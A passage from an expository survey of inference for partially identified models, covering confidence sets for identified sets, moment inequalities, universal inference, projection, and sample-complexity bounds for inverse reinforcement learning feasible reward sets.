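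Guido Imbens and Charles Manski pointed out in 2004 that there is often only one true value, even if the data cannot determine it. According to Molinari, this shifted the field's interest towards sets that cover each member of the identified set with 95% probability, but not necessarily all of them at once. If the true share is at the lower end of the identified set, a confidence interval can realistically miss it only by starting too high, because the upper end is 20 points away. The interval will almost never miss a true share in the middle. Extending each end by 1.645 standard errors is therefore enough, because a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than that only 5% of the time. The resulting interval is slightly shorter, from 37.5% to 62.5%.

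This reasoning fails when the identified interval is short. If only 2 people had not answered, the interval would be 0.2 points wide, and the confidence interval could miss the true share on either side. Extending by 1.645 standard errors would then give only about 91% coverage. Imbens and Manski's critical value c adjusts for the width. It solves

Φ(c + w/s) − Φ(−c) = 0.95,

where w is the estimated width of the interval, s is the standard error of its endpoints, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The critical value is 1.96 at a width of zero, about 1.77 at half a standard error and 1.68 at one standard error. For wider intervals it quickly approaches 1.645.

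An interval that always used 1.645 would have the right coverage for any fixed positive width once the sample was large enough. But at every sample size, coverage would be too low for some sufficiently small widths. Econometricians therefore usually ask for uniform coverage, meaning that beyond some sample size, coverage is at least close to 95% for every distribution the model allows.

In 2009, Jörg Stoye analysed a further weakness of Imbens and Manski's interval. The formula uses an estimated width, which must be unusually precise when the true width is near zero. The survey meets this requirement, because if everyone in the population answers, no sample has missing answers. Endpoints estimated separately may not, since their difference can be noisy even when the true endpoints coincide. According to Molinari, Stoye's correction first tests whether the endpoints are close together. If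 they are, it extends each end by 1.96 standard errors, and otherwise by 1.645.

A confidence set meant to cover only the true value never needs to be larger than one meant to cover the whole identified set, and it is often smaller. Molinari gives two reasons to cover the whole identified set anyway. First, a policymaker may want a decision that holds up under every objective that fits the data. Second, there is sometimes no single true value, as when survey respondents report ranges because they have no precise belief. A buyer who has never settled on a trade-off between two features might be a similar case.

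### Measuring misfit when the conditions are inequalities

The survey share had to satisfy two inequalities, one for each endpoint. Models of optimal choice also produce inequalities, often many. Suppose a driver takes a toll road whenever the expected time saved is worth more than the toll, and let θ be the value of a minute to the driver. On trips where the driver took the toll road, the toll averaged 2 and the saving averaged 10 minutes, so θ is at least 0.20. On trips where the driver declined, the toll averaged 3 for the same average saving, so θ is at most 0.30.

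These are moment inequalities, which means that they restrict averages. The driver will sometimes misjudge the traffic and pay for a saving that never comes, so single trips can violate them. If the misjudgements average out to zero, the averages still satisfy them:

average of (toll − θ × minutes saved) ≤ 0 on trips where the driver paid,

average of (θ × minutes saved − toll) ≤ 0 on trips where the driver declined.

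In general there are J conditions, each of which requires the average of some quantity mⱼ(θ) to be zero or negative. A common misfit, which econometricians call a criterion function, adds up the squared violations:

Q(θ) = Σⱼ [max(0, m̄ⱼ(θ)/σ̂ⱼ(θ))]².

Here m̄ⱼ(θ) and σ̂ⱼ(θ) are the sample mean and standard deviation of mⱼ(θ). Dividing by σ̂ⱼ(θ) prevents noisy conditions from dominating the sum. An inequality that holds by any margin adds nothing to Q, while an equation adds to Q if it deviates in either direction. If we knew the true averages exactly, Q would be zero for every θ in the identified set and positive for every other θ.

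In a finite sample, some members of the identified set will have a positive misfit by chance. Victor Chernozhukov, Han Hong and Elie Tamer (2007) proposed keeping every θ for which nQ(θ) ≤ c, where n is the sample size. They set c by estimating the level that the largest nQ(θ) in the identified set stays below in 95% of samples. The confidence set contains the whole identified set whenever that largest value is below c, but the 95% coverage holds only in large samples. Analysts usually estimate c by recomputing the misfit on many random subsets of the data. Chen, Christensen and Tamer (2015), in *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets*, describe this as computationally demanding and sensitive to the size of the subsets.

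### Finding out which inequalities bind

The confidence set can be smaller if it only has to cover each member of the identified set separately, because each candidate can then have its own critical value. That value depends on which inequalities bind at the candidate, meaning they hold with equality in the population. For the driver, the first inequality binds at θ = 0.20, the second binds at θ = 0.30, and neither binds at θ = 0.25. Sampling error makes a binding inequality look violated in about half of all samples. An inequality with plenty of slack almost never looks violated, so it has no effect on the critical value.

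Suppose ten inequalities have independent errors, and the misfit is the largest violation measured in standard errors. If only one inequality binds, the 95% critical value is 1.64. If all ten bind, it is 2.57, because there are ten chances of a large error. An analyst who always assumes the worst case and uses 2.57 would keep a candidate that violates the only relevant inequality by two standard errors.

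The data cannot fully settle which inequalities bind. The critical value depends on each inequality's slack measured in standard errors, and the sample estimates this only to within about one standard error. An inequality that binds is therefore hard to distinguish from one with a slack of half a standard error, even though their critical values differ. A large enough sample reveals any fixed amount of slack, but smaller amounts are still hard to distinguish from zero, so the problem of uniform coverage remains.

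Donald Andrews and Gustavo Soares (2010) handle this with generalised moment selection. The analyst measures each inequality's apparent slack in standard errors and divides it by a number that grows slowly with the sample size, such as √(ln n), which is about 3.0 for 10,000 observations. The analyst then simulates random errors with the same variances and correlations as the sampling errors, subtracts each inequality's reduced slack from its simulated error, and records the largest violation, or zero if there is none. After many repetitions, the critical value is the 95th percentile of the recorded values.

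An inequality with an apparent slack of 30 standard errors still has a slack of about 10 after the division, so it never matters in the simulation. One with a slack of 1 standard error has only 0.33 left, so it is nearly binding in the simulation. The division guards against mistaking sampling error for real slack. The resulting sets have uniform coverage of each member of the identified set in large samples. The theory allows many choices of the slowly growing number, though, and in a finite sample the choice can affect which candidates are rejected.

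### Preference orderings as candidates

Candidates can be rankings as well as numbers. *A Random Attention Model* (Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues, 2019) uses generalised moment selection to test complete rankings of the options. In its model, a shopper has a fixed ranking but notices only some of the available options, which can vary at random, and picks the best one noticed. The main restriction is that removing an option never makes the shopper less likely to notice a particular group of options that did not include it.

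Choices can still reveal preferences under this weak assumption. Suppose the shopper prefers b to a. Whenever the shopper chooses a from a menu that includes b, the shopper must have noticed a group of options without b. Removing b from the menu makes each such group at least as likely to be noticed, so the shopper should choose a at least as often as before. If the shopper instead chooses a less often after b is removed, the shopper must prefer a to b. Every ranking therefore implies a list of inequalities between choice probabilities, which the analyst can test without modelling attention further.

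For example, suppose the shopper chooses a 40% of the time from the menu {a, b, c} but only 30% of the time from {a, c}, with 400 choices from each menu. The difference of 10 percentage points is about 3.0 standard errors. Each ranking of the three options implies three inequalities, and even if all three bind, the critical value is at most about 2.13. The test therefore rejects all three rankings that place b above a. If the other inequalities hold in the sample, the confidence set contains the remaining rankings, which are abc, acb and cab, from best to worst. With only 100 choices per menu, the difference would be 1.5 standard errors and all six rankings would remain.

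The set can also be empty, which is evidence against the model. More often, it is too large. If removing an option never reduces the probability of choosing any other, every ranking fits. In one of Cattaneo and colleagues' examples, the shopper chooses a over b two-thirds of the time and b over c two-thirds of the time, yet all six rankings fit because inattention could explain these majorities. If we also assume that the shopper considers both options often enough when there are only two, only the ranking abc fits.

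The number of possible rankings limits the method, since it grows from 120 for five options to more than 3.6 million for ten. However, the analyst can get the inequalities for each new ranking by relabelling those for another.

### Likelihood-ratio sets

If the behavioural model gives a probability for every choice, as logit choice does, the likelihood supplies a natural misfit. The analyst compares the log-likelihood of a candidate θ with that of the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂, and keeps the candidate if

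ln L(θ̂) − ln L(θ) ≤ 1.92.

The threshold for 95% coverage in large samples depends on how many independent combinations of parameters the data can determine. It is 1.92 (half the square of 1.96) for one combination, 3.0 for two, and 9.2 for ten. The buyer has two weights, but the likelihood depends only on their sum, so 1.92 is correct. It gives a strip from 0.43 to 1.29, close to the one from the normal approximation.

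In a model with dozens of parameters, an analyst may not know how many combinations of them the data determine. Chen and colleagues avoid needing this number by finding the threshold through simulation. The analyst draws thousands of values of θ from a distribution proportional to the likelihood times a prior, usually a flat one, and calculates the log-likelihood at each draw. The 95% confidence set contains every θ whose log-likelihood is at or above the 5th percentile of these values.

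This works because the data determine the maximum of the likelihood even when they don't determine θ. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the likelihood ratios of the draws have the same distribution as the likelihood ratio of the identified set over repeated samples. The simulated threshold therefore reflects the right number of combinations. The guarantee covers the whole identified set and requires a correctly specified likelihood or an optimally weighted set of moment conditions.

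It would be a mistake to report the middle 90% of the same draws for one parameter, as is more common. In the buyer's case, the draws of θ₁ would spread out along the segment, and the middle 90% would cut off its ends, even though the ends fit as well as the middle. Chen and colleagues simulated surveys of 100 people in which about a fifth of the answers were missing. Intervals made from the middle 90% of the draws covered the whole identified interval in only 42% of samples. Intervals from their own method for single parameters, also with nominal coverage of 90%, covered it in 92%. These were hardly longer than intervals from generalised moment selection, which are designed to cover only the true value.

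### Guarantees at any sample size

The likelihood-ratio methods so far rely on large samples. Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, give a version that has at least 95% coverage at every sample size. The analyst splits the data into two parts and uses one part to compute any estimate, θ̂₁. On the other part, the analyst computes the likelihood ratio

T(θ) = L₀(θ̂₁)/L₀(θ),

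where L₀ is the likelihood of the choices in that part alone. The confidence set contains every θ for which T(θ) is at most 20.

The proof treats θ̂₁ as fixed, since it comes from separate data. To find the expected value of T at the true θ, we multiply T by the true probability of each possible sequence of choices and add up the results. The true probability cancels with the denominator of T, leaving the probabilities that θ̂₁ assigns to the sequences, which add up to at most 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding 20, so the set misses the true θ at most 5% of the time.

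On the log scale, the threshold is ln 20, or about 3.0, compared with 1.92 for the standard one-parameter test. Wasserman and colleagues warn against judging the size of the sets by their thresholds. The standard test compares θ with the estimate that best fits the same data, whereas θ̂₁ comes from other data and fits less well, which makes T smaller and the set larger. Evaluating the likelihood on only part of the data also enlarges the set.

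For the buyer, suppose the analyst splits the choices into two halves and A's share is 70% in both. The universal set then runs from 0.12 to 1.65. Its width of 1.53 is nearly twice that of the normal strip. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) reports comparisons in which universal sets shrank at the same rate as standard ones, with radii less than twice as large. The universal set also depends on how the analyst splits the data. *Gaussian Universal Likelihood Ratio Testing* notes that averaging T over many random splits, which can reduce this dependence, preserves the guarantee.

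Universal inference suits partially identified models well. The proof does not require θ to be identified, and if many values maximise the likelihood, any of them can serve as θ̂₁. All members of the identified set have the same likelihood, so a universal set that contains the true θ contains the whole identified set. But the guarantee assumes independent observations and, as *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (2023) emphasises, a correctly specified model.

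Some behavioural models, which econometricians call incomplete, don't supply a likelihood. For instance, a game may have several equilibria, and the model may not determine which one the players will choose. *Universal Inference for Incomplete Discrete Choice Models* (Kaido and Zhang, 2025) extends the universal method to these models and keeps its validity at any sample size. The procedure needs no moment selection, resampling or simulation.

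Li and Henry (2022), in *Finite-Sample Inference in Partially Identified and Incomplete Models*, also obtain coverage of the true parameter in finite samples, but they do so by simulating the model's unobserved variables and inverting a test. In one of their experiments, choosers considered only some of the options, and which ones they considered was correlated across observations. The correlation severely distorted methods that assume independent observations, but Li and Henry's test still controlled its error rate.

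### Reporting a set with many dimensions

With two weights, the confidence set is a strip that can be plotted, but in ten dimensions the set is hard even to compute. Test inversion only lets the analyst check whether a given candidate θ is in the set. That is enough to answer some questions, such as whether a particular objective is still possible.

Mapping the whole set is much harder. A grid with 100 values per parameter has 10,000 points for two parameters and 10²⁰ for ten. Molinari notes that even eight or ten parameters can make computation extremely challenging. In a study of airlines' decisions to enter markets, Federico Ciliberto and Tamer (2009) had about 20 parameters and tens of thousands of inequalities. They searched many candidates at random and kept those that passed, a method that can miss parts of the set. Li and Henry speed up the work with a quick preliminary test that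 uses the same critical value for every candidate, so only the survivors need the full test. Chen and colleagues' draws also show the analyst where to look, because they concentrate near the identified set. They applied their methods to models with 17 and 46 parameters.

Readers often want to know about a single coefficient. The simplest approach is projection, which reports the smallest and largest values of that coefficient among the candidates in the set. For the buyer, projecting the normal strip onto θ₁ gives −1.58 to 2.

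Projection is valid but often gives intervals that are too long, because the original set is built to cover all the coefficients at once. Molinari illustrates this with ten point-identified regression coefficients whose estimates have independent errors. A 95% interval for one coefficient extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, while the interval projected from the 95% set for all ten extends 4.28. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, nominal 90% projected intervals covered the identified interval about 97% of the time.

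In *Confidence Intervals for Projections of Partially Identified Parameters* (2016), Molinari, Hiroaki Kaido and Stoye developed calibrated projection to remove this excess. They lower the critical values until the interval for the chosen coefficient has the stated coverage, without requiring the same of the full set. The analyst then solves two optimisation problems to find the coefficient's smallest and largest values among the candidates that pass. The resulting interval has uniform coverage of the true coefficient in large samples.

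The optimisation is difficult because the critical value differs between candidates and has no formula. The algorithm computes it for some candidates, fits a smooth surface through the results and uses the surface to choose which candidate to examine next. It takes the endpoints only from candidates whose critical values it has computed, so errors in the surface cannot add a candidate that should fail the test.

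Another approach, called profiling, fixes the coefficient at one value and finds the best fit over all values of the other parameters. The interval contains every value of the coefficient whose best fit is good enough. For likelihood models, Chen and colleagues show that under certain conditions an analyst can keep each value whose best log-likelihood is within 1.92 (the standard threshold) of the overall maximum. This is slightly conservative but requires no simulation.

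### Bounds on predicted choices

Analysts sometimes infer preferences to predict choices from a menu that nobody has faced yet. They can then skip the parameters and report the range of predictions that fit the data.

Suppose half of all travellers choose a car when the alternative is a blue bus, and the operator adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. The logit model predicts that the car's share will fall to one third. Intuitively, it should stay at one half, because the red bus should mainly take passengers from the blue one. If we assume only that every traveller has a fixed ranking of the three options, the car's share could be anywhere between zero and one half. It cannot rise, because anyone who picks the car from three options would also pick it from two, but it could fall to zero if every car driver preferred the red bus.

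Scheid, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling*, compute such bounds for populations whose distribution of tastes is unknown. The upper bound is the highest predicted share under any distribution of tastes that reproduces the observed choice probabilities. Finding it is a linear program because the predicted share and the observed probabilities are both averages over the population.

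Every linear program has a companion problem called its dual. Here, the dual is to find the lowest upper bound on the prediction that can be built from the observed probabilities. Each such bound is a weighted sum of observed probabilities, plus a constant, that is at least as high as the prediction for every possible type of traveller. In the example, the car's share against the blue bus is one such bound. Under Scheid and colleagues' conditions, a single set of weights gives the lowest bound, and the same set still does if the observed probabilities change slightly. The estimated bound then behaves like a weighted sum of observed shares, so it has a normal distribution in large samples and the analyst can calculate its standard error. If two sets of weights tied for the lowest bound, the normal approximation could fail.

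Scheid and colleagues warn that solving the program for only a finite list of possible types can make the interval too narrow. If the list left out travellers who rank the red bus above the car and the car above the blue bus, the lower bound in the example would rise from zero to one half. They prove that reaching any value in the interval takes at most two more types than the number of independent restrictions from the data, provided the analyst is free to choose which types to use.

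This leads to a membership test for predictions, in which an algorithm looks for a small group of types that reproduces both the observed choice probabilities and the candidate prediction. If it finds one, the prediction is possible. If it doesn't, the prediction may still be possible, because the algorithm is only guaranteed to succeed from starting points close enough to a solution.

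## How a larger sample shrinks the set

A larger sample makes a confidence set smaller, but the set shrinks towards the identified set, which may itself contain many objectives. Suppose the analyst records 10,000 of the buyer's choices instead of 100, and the share of A is still 70%. The standard error of the log-odds falls from 0.218 to 0.0218, and the normal-approximation strip becomes

0.80 ≤ θ₁ + θ₂ ≤ 0.89.

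The strip from 10,000 choices is a tenth as wide as the one from 100 but just as long, so the range of θ₁ within it hardly changes. The range is −1.58 to 2 with 100 choices and −1.20 to 2 with 10,000, and it would be −1.15 to 2 with an unlimited number of choices.

### The distance between two sets

Statisticians judge a point estimate by its distance from the true value. They usually judge a set estimate, such as a confidence set, by its Hausdorff distance from the identified set. This is the larger of two distances, the one from the identified set to the farthest point of the confidence set and the one from the confidence set to the farthest point of the identified set. The first is large if the confidence set includes points far from the identified set, and the second is large if the identified set has points far from the confidence set.

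If the buyer's true probability of choosing A is exactly 70%, the strip contains the whole segment, so the second distance is zero. With 100 choices, the first distance is 0.43, measured from a corner of the strip with weights (−1.58, 2) to the nearest point of the segment, its end at (−1.15, 2). With 10,000 choices, it is 0.043.

A single estimate does badly by Hausdorff distance. The pair (0.42, 0.42) is the midpoint of the segment but is 2.23 from either end, and more data cannot reduce that distance. The Hausdorff distance goes to zero only if the estimated set comes to contain everything that fits and nothing else.

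### The rate of convergence in games

Liao and colleagues prove such a result for zero-sum games. Their confidence set keeps every θ of limited length whose squared error in the estimated linear equations is below a threshold proportional to 1/N. For N observed plays of a game with m and n actions, the Hausdorff distance between this set and the identified set is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

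C × √[(m² + n² + (m + n) ln(1/δ)) / N],

where C does not depend on N. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many plays. This N^(−1/2) rate is the same as for a point estimate in an identified game, so estimating the whole set costs nothing in terms of the rate.

Because the equations are linear, a candidate's squared error grows with the square of its distance from the solutions. So if the threshold for the squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, the largest distance at which a candidate still passes falls in proportion to 1/√N.

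The argument has an exception when the solutions only just satisfy the limit on the length of θ. Suppose there are two weights, the limit allows a disc of radius 1, and the true solutions form a line that touches the disc at a single point. The identified set is then that point. But a strip of width s along the line cuts off a sliver of the disc that extends about √(2s) to either side, which is much longer than s when s is small. The distance then shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many plays.

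With C held fixed, doubling both players' numbers of actions roughly doubles the bound. The full effect is larger because C depends on the probability of the rarest action. The equations use logarithms of choice probabilities, which are hard to estimate for rare actions. An action with a probability of 1% turns up about 10 times in 1,000 plays, so its estimated probability is typically off by about a third. The rarest of m actions has a probability of at most 1/m, so C grows with the number of actions. If the players choose all their actions about equally often, doubling the number of actions comes closer to quadrupling the bound. Players who seldom make mistakes are harder to learn from, since they rarely take their worse actions.

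For games that unfold over several stages, Liao and colleagues obtain the same rate in the number of recorded episodes, up to logarithmic factors. They assume that players reach every state with at least some minimum probability at every stage, because the analyst estimates the strategies separately in each state. In a second version, known features of states and actions determine the strategies through a logit formula, so data from one state also help estimate the strategies in others. That version drops the minimum-probability assumption but guarantees only that the rewards are accurate on average over the states that the players visit.

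### Simulated games

Liao and colleagues also ran simulations, with 100 repetitions at each sample size from 1,000 to 1,000,000 plays. In the first game, one player had 4 actions and the other had 6, and two identified weights determined the payoffs. The errors in the estimated weights and payoffs fell at close to the N^(−1/2) rate as the number of plays, N, grew.

The second game had 6 actions per player and six weights. Its ten equations could have identified the weights if at least six of the equations had been independent, but fewer were. Even with a million plays, the estimated weights and payoffs did not converge to the true values, but the strategies implied by the estimated payoffs did converge to the true strategies.

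In each run, the algorithm reported one parameter from the confidence set, and all the errors are for that parameter. The simulations did not measure how often the set contained every feasible parameter, or the set's Hausdorff distance from the identified set. The threshold was 1,000/N, whereas the theoretical threshold is calculated from the players' true choice probabilities. The results show that the reported parameters predict behaviour well, but they do not test the theorem about the set.

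A third simulation used a game with 4 states, 6 stages and 5 actions per player. The behaviour error in the table below is the total variation distance between the predicted and true strategies, summed over the two players. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two strategies assign to the same group of actions.

| Sample size | Mean reward error | Mean behaviour error |
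|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

At the N^(−1/2) rate, a sample ten times as large would divide both errors by about 3.2. The behaviour error fell by a factor of 2.9, which is close, but the reward error fell by a factor of only 1.7, and the last doubling of the sample reduced it by 8%. Liao and colleagues conclude that their method is statistically consistent, meaning the error would vanish with unlimited data. The reward errors are weak evidence for this, because they fit an error that levels off well above zero equally well.

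### How many samples inverse reinforcement learning needs

Metelli and colleagues ask how many samples an analyst needs to learn a single agent's feasible set to a given accuracy. The analyst can pick any state, action and stage and observe a random next state, as in a simulator that can start anywhere. In the main results, the analyst already knows the expert's policy and only has to estimate the transition probabilities. The estimated set contains every reward that would be feasible if those estimates were exact.

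The distance between two reward functions is their largest difference across all states, actions and stages. This standard is strict because it counts an error even if it occurs only in a state that nobody ever reaches.

Small errors in the transition probabilities cause only small errors in the set of feasible rewards. The proof uses the explicit form of a feasible reward, which combines the losses A from avoided actions, the value V of the current state and the expected value of the next state. We take any reward that is feasible in the true environment, keep its A and V, and recompute the expected value with the estimated probabilities. The new reward has the right form, so it is feasible in the estimated environment. It differs from the original only by the error in the expected value, which is at most the number of remaining stages times the summed absolute errors in the transition probabilities.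 The new reward may fall slightly outside the limits of −1 and 1, but dividing it by a number just above 1 brings it back inside without changing which actions are optimal. Every reward in the true set is therefore close to one in the estimated set, and the same argument shows that every reward in the estimated set is close to one in the true set.

If ρ is the largest such difference, the Hausdorff distance is at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ). With 12 stages and summed errors of at most 0.001 for every action, ρ is at most 0.012, so the distance is at most 0.024.

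To prove a lower bound on the sample size, Metelli and colleagues construct environments that are hard to tell apart. Suppose every action leads to a good state with probability 50%, except perhaps one, whose probability is slightly higher, 50% + e. The state reached determines the rewards for the rest of the problem, so the feasible sets for e = 0 and e > 0 differ by roughly e times the number of stages H. An analyst who wants an error below ε must therefore detect an e of about ε/H, which takes about H²/ε² observations. The exceptional action could be any of the A actions in any of the S states and H stages, so the total is about H³SA/ε². A second family of environments slightly alters the probabilities of many next states at once, which adds another factor of S.

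The resulting lower bound on the expected number of samples is

(H³SA / 1024ε²) × (½ ln(1/δ) + S/5),

where δ is the probability of failure. Metelli and colleagues also analyse a simple algorithm that samples every combination of state, action and stage equally often. With probability at least 1 − δ it needs no more than

(8H³SA / ε²) × (ln(SAH/δ) + (S − 1)K)

samples, where K is another logarithmic term. They say that the two bounds match up to logarithmic factors.

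Consider a small problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 12 stages, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. The lower bound is about 29,000 samples and the upper bound about 7.3 billion. There are 480 combinations of state, action and stage, so this is about 60 samples for each combination in one case and 15 million in the other. (The lower figure is slightly generous. The appendix proves the S/5 term only for at least 16 states and 130 stages, and without it the bound is about 15,500.)

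The upper bound is about 250,000 times the lower one. The constants 8 and 1/1024 account for a factor of 8,192, and the bracketed expressions, which contain the logarithms, account for the remaining factor of 31. Bounds that match up to logarithmic factors establish only how the required number of samples grows. It increases about fourfold when ε is halved, eightfold when the number of stages doubles, and twofold when the number of actions doubles. The bounds are too far apart to determine whether this small problem requires a hundred thousand samples or a billion.

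Both bounds also describe the worst case, and an easier environment may need far fewer samples. If the transition probabilities are the same at every stage, the analyst can pool the stages, which replaces H³ with H². The bounds for the small problem are then about 4,800 and 590 million.

The required sample is large partly because every reward in the set needs a close neighbour. Earlier analyses required a close neighbour only for one chosen reference reward. For a single fixed reward, errors in the estimated probabilities of different next states tend to cancel. But a large enough set includes some rewards whose values are high where the estimated probabilities are too high and low where they are too low, so the errors add up. The sample has to be large enough to limit all of these errors at once.

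An accuracy of 0.1 is a reasonable requirement for this problem. Metelli and colleagues show that an agent who plans with a reward from the estimated set may lose up to 2Hε compared with the best policy for a matching true reward. Here the bound is 2.4, and total rewards can range from −12 to 12.

Rare actions are a problem if the analyst doesn't know the expert's policy. Under the always-optimal model, it matters only whether the expert ever takes an action. If the expert takes an action 1% of the time in some state, there is a 37% chance that the analyst won't see it in 100 visits to that state. The analyst would then treat the action as avoided and include rewards that make it much worse than the others, and the estimated set could be at a distance of 1 or more from the true one. Metelli and colleagues therefore assume a known minimum probability for every action that the expert uses.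 As this minimum approaches zero, the required sample size goes to infinity.

### When a tiny error moves the whole set

The continuity result allows any reward function with values between −1 and 1. Analysts often restrict the reward further, for example by requiring it to depend only on the state. Metelli and colleagues show that such restrictions can make continuity fail.

In their first example, the expert chooses between two actions. The chosen action leads to state P with a probability slightly above one half, say 50.1%, and otherwise to state M. The alternative leads to each state with equal probability. If the reward depends only on the state, the choice is optimal exactly when P is worth at least as much as M. If the analyst estimates the 50.1% as 49.9%, the expert seems to prefer the action that leads to M more often, so the estimated set contains the rewards under which M is worth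 at least as much as P.

The true set includes a reward of 1 for P and −1 for M. The closest reward in the estimated set gives 0 to both, so the distance between the sets is at least 1. This holds for any error, however small, that puts the estimate on the wrong side of one half. If the true probability is exactly one half, every reward fits, but almost any estimate will exclude nearly half of them, even with a billion observations.

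The problem disappears if the reward can depend on the action as well as the state. Under the wrong estimate, rewards of 1 and −1 make the expert's action look worse by 0.002. A bonus of 0.002 for taking that action makes it optimal again, so there is a feasible reward very close to the true one. A reward that depends only on the state can't include this bonus. Requiring the reward to be the same at every stage causes a similar jump, of at least 1/4 in the paper's example.

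A third restriction, used by some methods, requires the expert's action to beat every avoided action by at least a given margin, and it can empty the set altogether. Suppose the expert's action reaches P 51% of the time, the alternative reaches it 50% of the time, and the agent then stays in P or M for 100 more stages. The expert's action can be better by at most 4, with up to 2 from the difference in immediate rewards and up to 0.01 × 2 × 100 = 2 from the extra percentage point. If the required margin is 4, a reward with the most extreme values just reaches it, so the true set is not empty. But if the analyst estimates the 51% as 50.9%, the largest possible advantage falls to 3.8 and no reward qualifies. The analyst would wrongly conclude that no objective explains the expert's behaviour.

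In each case, the estimated set is computed as if the estimated probabilities were exact, so a candidate that violates a condition by 0.002 is excluded just like one that violates it by 2. The analyst can solve this by adding slack to the conditions. If the set keeps every reward whose violation is no larger than sampling error could explain, the true rewards remain in it. The thresholds in the confidence sets for games and moment inequalities provide the same slack.

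Adding a tolerance does not make an uninformative sample informative. In the first example, no state-only reward between −1 and 1 violates the condition by more than 0.002, so a tolerance above 0.002 keeps all of them. Keeping them all is correct when the sample cannot distinguish 50.1% from 50%. Distinguishing the two reliably takes about a million observations of the expert's action. The tolerance must also shrink as the data accumulate, or the set will stay larger than the identified set.

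The same distinction applies when the feasible set is continuous. An estimated set within ε of the true set can leave out rewards that fit, so it is not yet a confidence set. If the analyst adds every reward within ε of some member, the enlarged set contains the whole feasible set with probability at least 1 − δ and is therefore a confidence set.

### Actions that nobody tried

So far the analyst could sample every action in every state. In most applications the analyst has only a fixed record of past behaviour, and some actions do not appear in it. The analyst can't learn where those actions lead from more records of the same kind, so this is an identification problem.

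Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, consider an analyst who has two such records, one from the expert and one from another agent that may have tried more actions. They call a reward feasible if the expert's policy earns the highest possible total from the starting state. Under this definition, it doesn't matter what the expert would do in states it never reaches, but the consequences of untried actions still matter.

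Suppose every recorded driver turned left, which leads to the harbour, and nobody turned right. The analyst doesn't know whether the right-hand road leads to a beach or a quarry. One candidate objective gives 0.5 to the harbour, 0.8 to the beach and −1 to the quarry. It explains the drivers' choice if the right-hand road leads to the quarry, but not if it leads to the beach. Another candidate, which gives the harbour a higher value than either other place, explains the choice in both cases.

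Lazzati and colleagues define two sets to handle this. The inner set contains the rewards that fit under every transition model consistent with the record, and the outer set contains those that fit under at least one. In the example, both candidates are in the outer set, but only the second is in the inner set. The true feasible set always lies between the two. The researchers prove that these are the tightest such sets learnable from the record, and that they are equal if the record covers every action in every state.

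The inner set is never empty, because a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others fits the expert's behaviour no matter what the unknown actions do. But this reward merely restates that behaviour, so a non-empty inner set doesn't mean the analyst has learned much about the objective.

As the number of records grows, the estimates converge to the inner and outer sets, but the gap between the two sets remains, like the 20-point gap in the survey with missing answers.

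The expert's record must be long enough to include every state the expert ever reaches, and this length doesn't depend on ε. For instance, if the expert reaches some state in 1% of trajectories, about 460 trajectories give a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. The other record must be long enough to estimate transition probabilities, so its length grows in proportion to 1/ε².

A simple algorithm inserts the estimated probabilities into the two definitions, but sampling error can then put a wrong reward in the inner set or exclude a right one from the outer set. Lazzati and colleagues propose a more cautious version that first builds a confidence set of transition models. The estimated inner set keeps only the rewards that fit under all of these models, and the estimated outer set keeps every reward that fits under at least one. With high probability, the true feasible set then lies between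 the two estimates, whatever accuracy the record allows, but this version needs more data than the simple one to reach a given accuracy.

The outer estimate works like the other confidence sets for a whole identified set, since a reward outside it is almost certainly wrong. The inner estimate is new because it contains only rewards that almost certainly explain the expert's behaviour, a guarantee that an ordinary confidence set cannot give. Analysts can use either set without writing it out, because an algorithm can check a proposed reward by computing the highest and lowest long-run values of each action over the possible transition models.

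### Large state spaces

The number of samples needed to estimate the feasible set grows with the number of states, which makes estimation impractical in an environment with millions of states. A common remedy is to assume that rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in d known features, which leaves far fewer numbers to estimate.

Even under this assumption, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that the number of observations of the expert needed to estimate the feasible set must grow at least in proportion to the number of states. This holds even if the expert never randomises and the analyst can ask what it would do in any state. If the analyst already knows the expert's policy, their bound no longer depends on the number of states, so the difficulty lies in learning what the expert does in every state.

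Their alternative is to measure how badly each reward fits. The incompatibility of a reward r is

(highest possible expected total under r) − (the expert's expected total under r).

A reward's incompatibility is zero if the reward is feasible and positive otherwise. In the paper's example, a person can eat a muffin, a cake or a bad vegetable soup, and chooses the muffin. One candidate reward gives 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and −1 to the soup. A second gives −1 to the muffin and the cake and 1 to the soup. The feasible set excludes both, but the first has an incompatibility of only 0.01, compared with 2 for the second.

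A reward can have low incompatibility and still be wrong about the options the person didn't choose. A third candidate, with 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup, also scores 0.01, even if the person loves cake and hates soup. The choice of the muffin doesn't show which of the other two the person prefers.

Incompatibility is easier to estimate than the feasible set because it depends on the expert's behaviour only through an average. When rewards are linear in d features, the analyst needs only the expert's average total of each feature, which is d numbers per stage. States the expert rarely visits contribute little to these averages. Under the linear assumptions, Lazzati and colleagues obtain an algorithm whose required sample size depends on d and the number of stages but not on the number of states. The analyst gives the algorithm one candidate reward at a time and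 learns whether that reward's incompatibility is below a chosen threshold.

Incompatibility is therefore a misfit in the same sense as before, and the rewards at or below a threshold form a set. A threshold of zero gives the feasible set, and raising the threshold adds more rewards. If the algorithm estimates every reward's incompatibility to within ε, then keeping all rewards with an estimate of at most ε retains the whole feasible set. Any other reward kept has a true incompatibility of at most 2ε.

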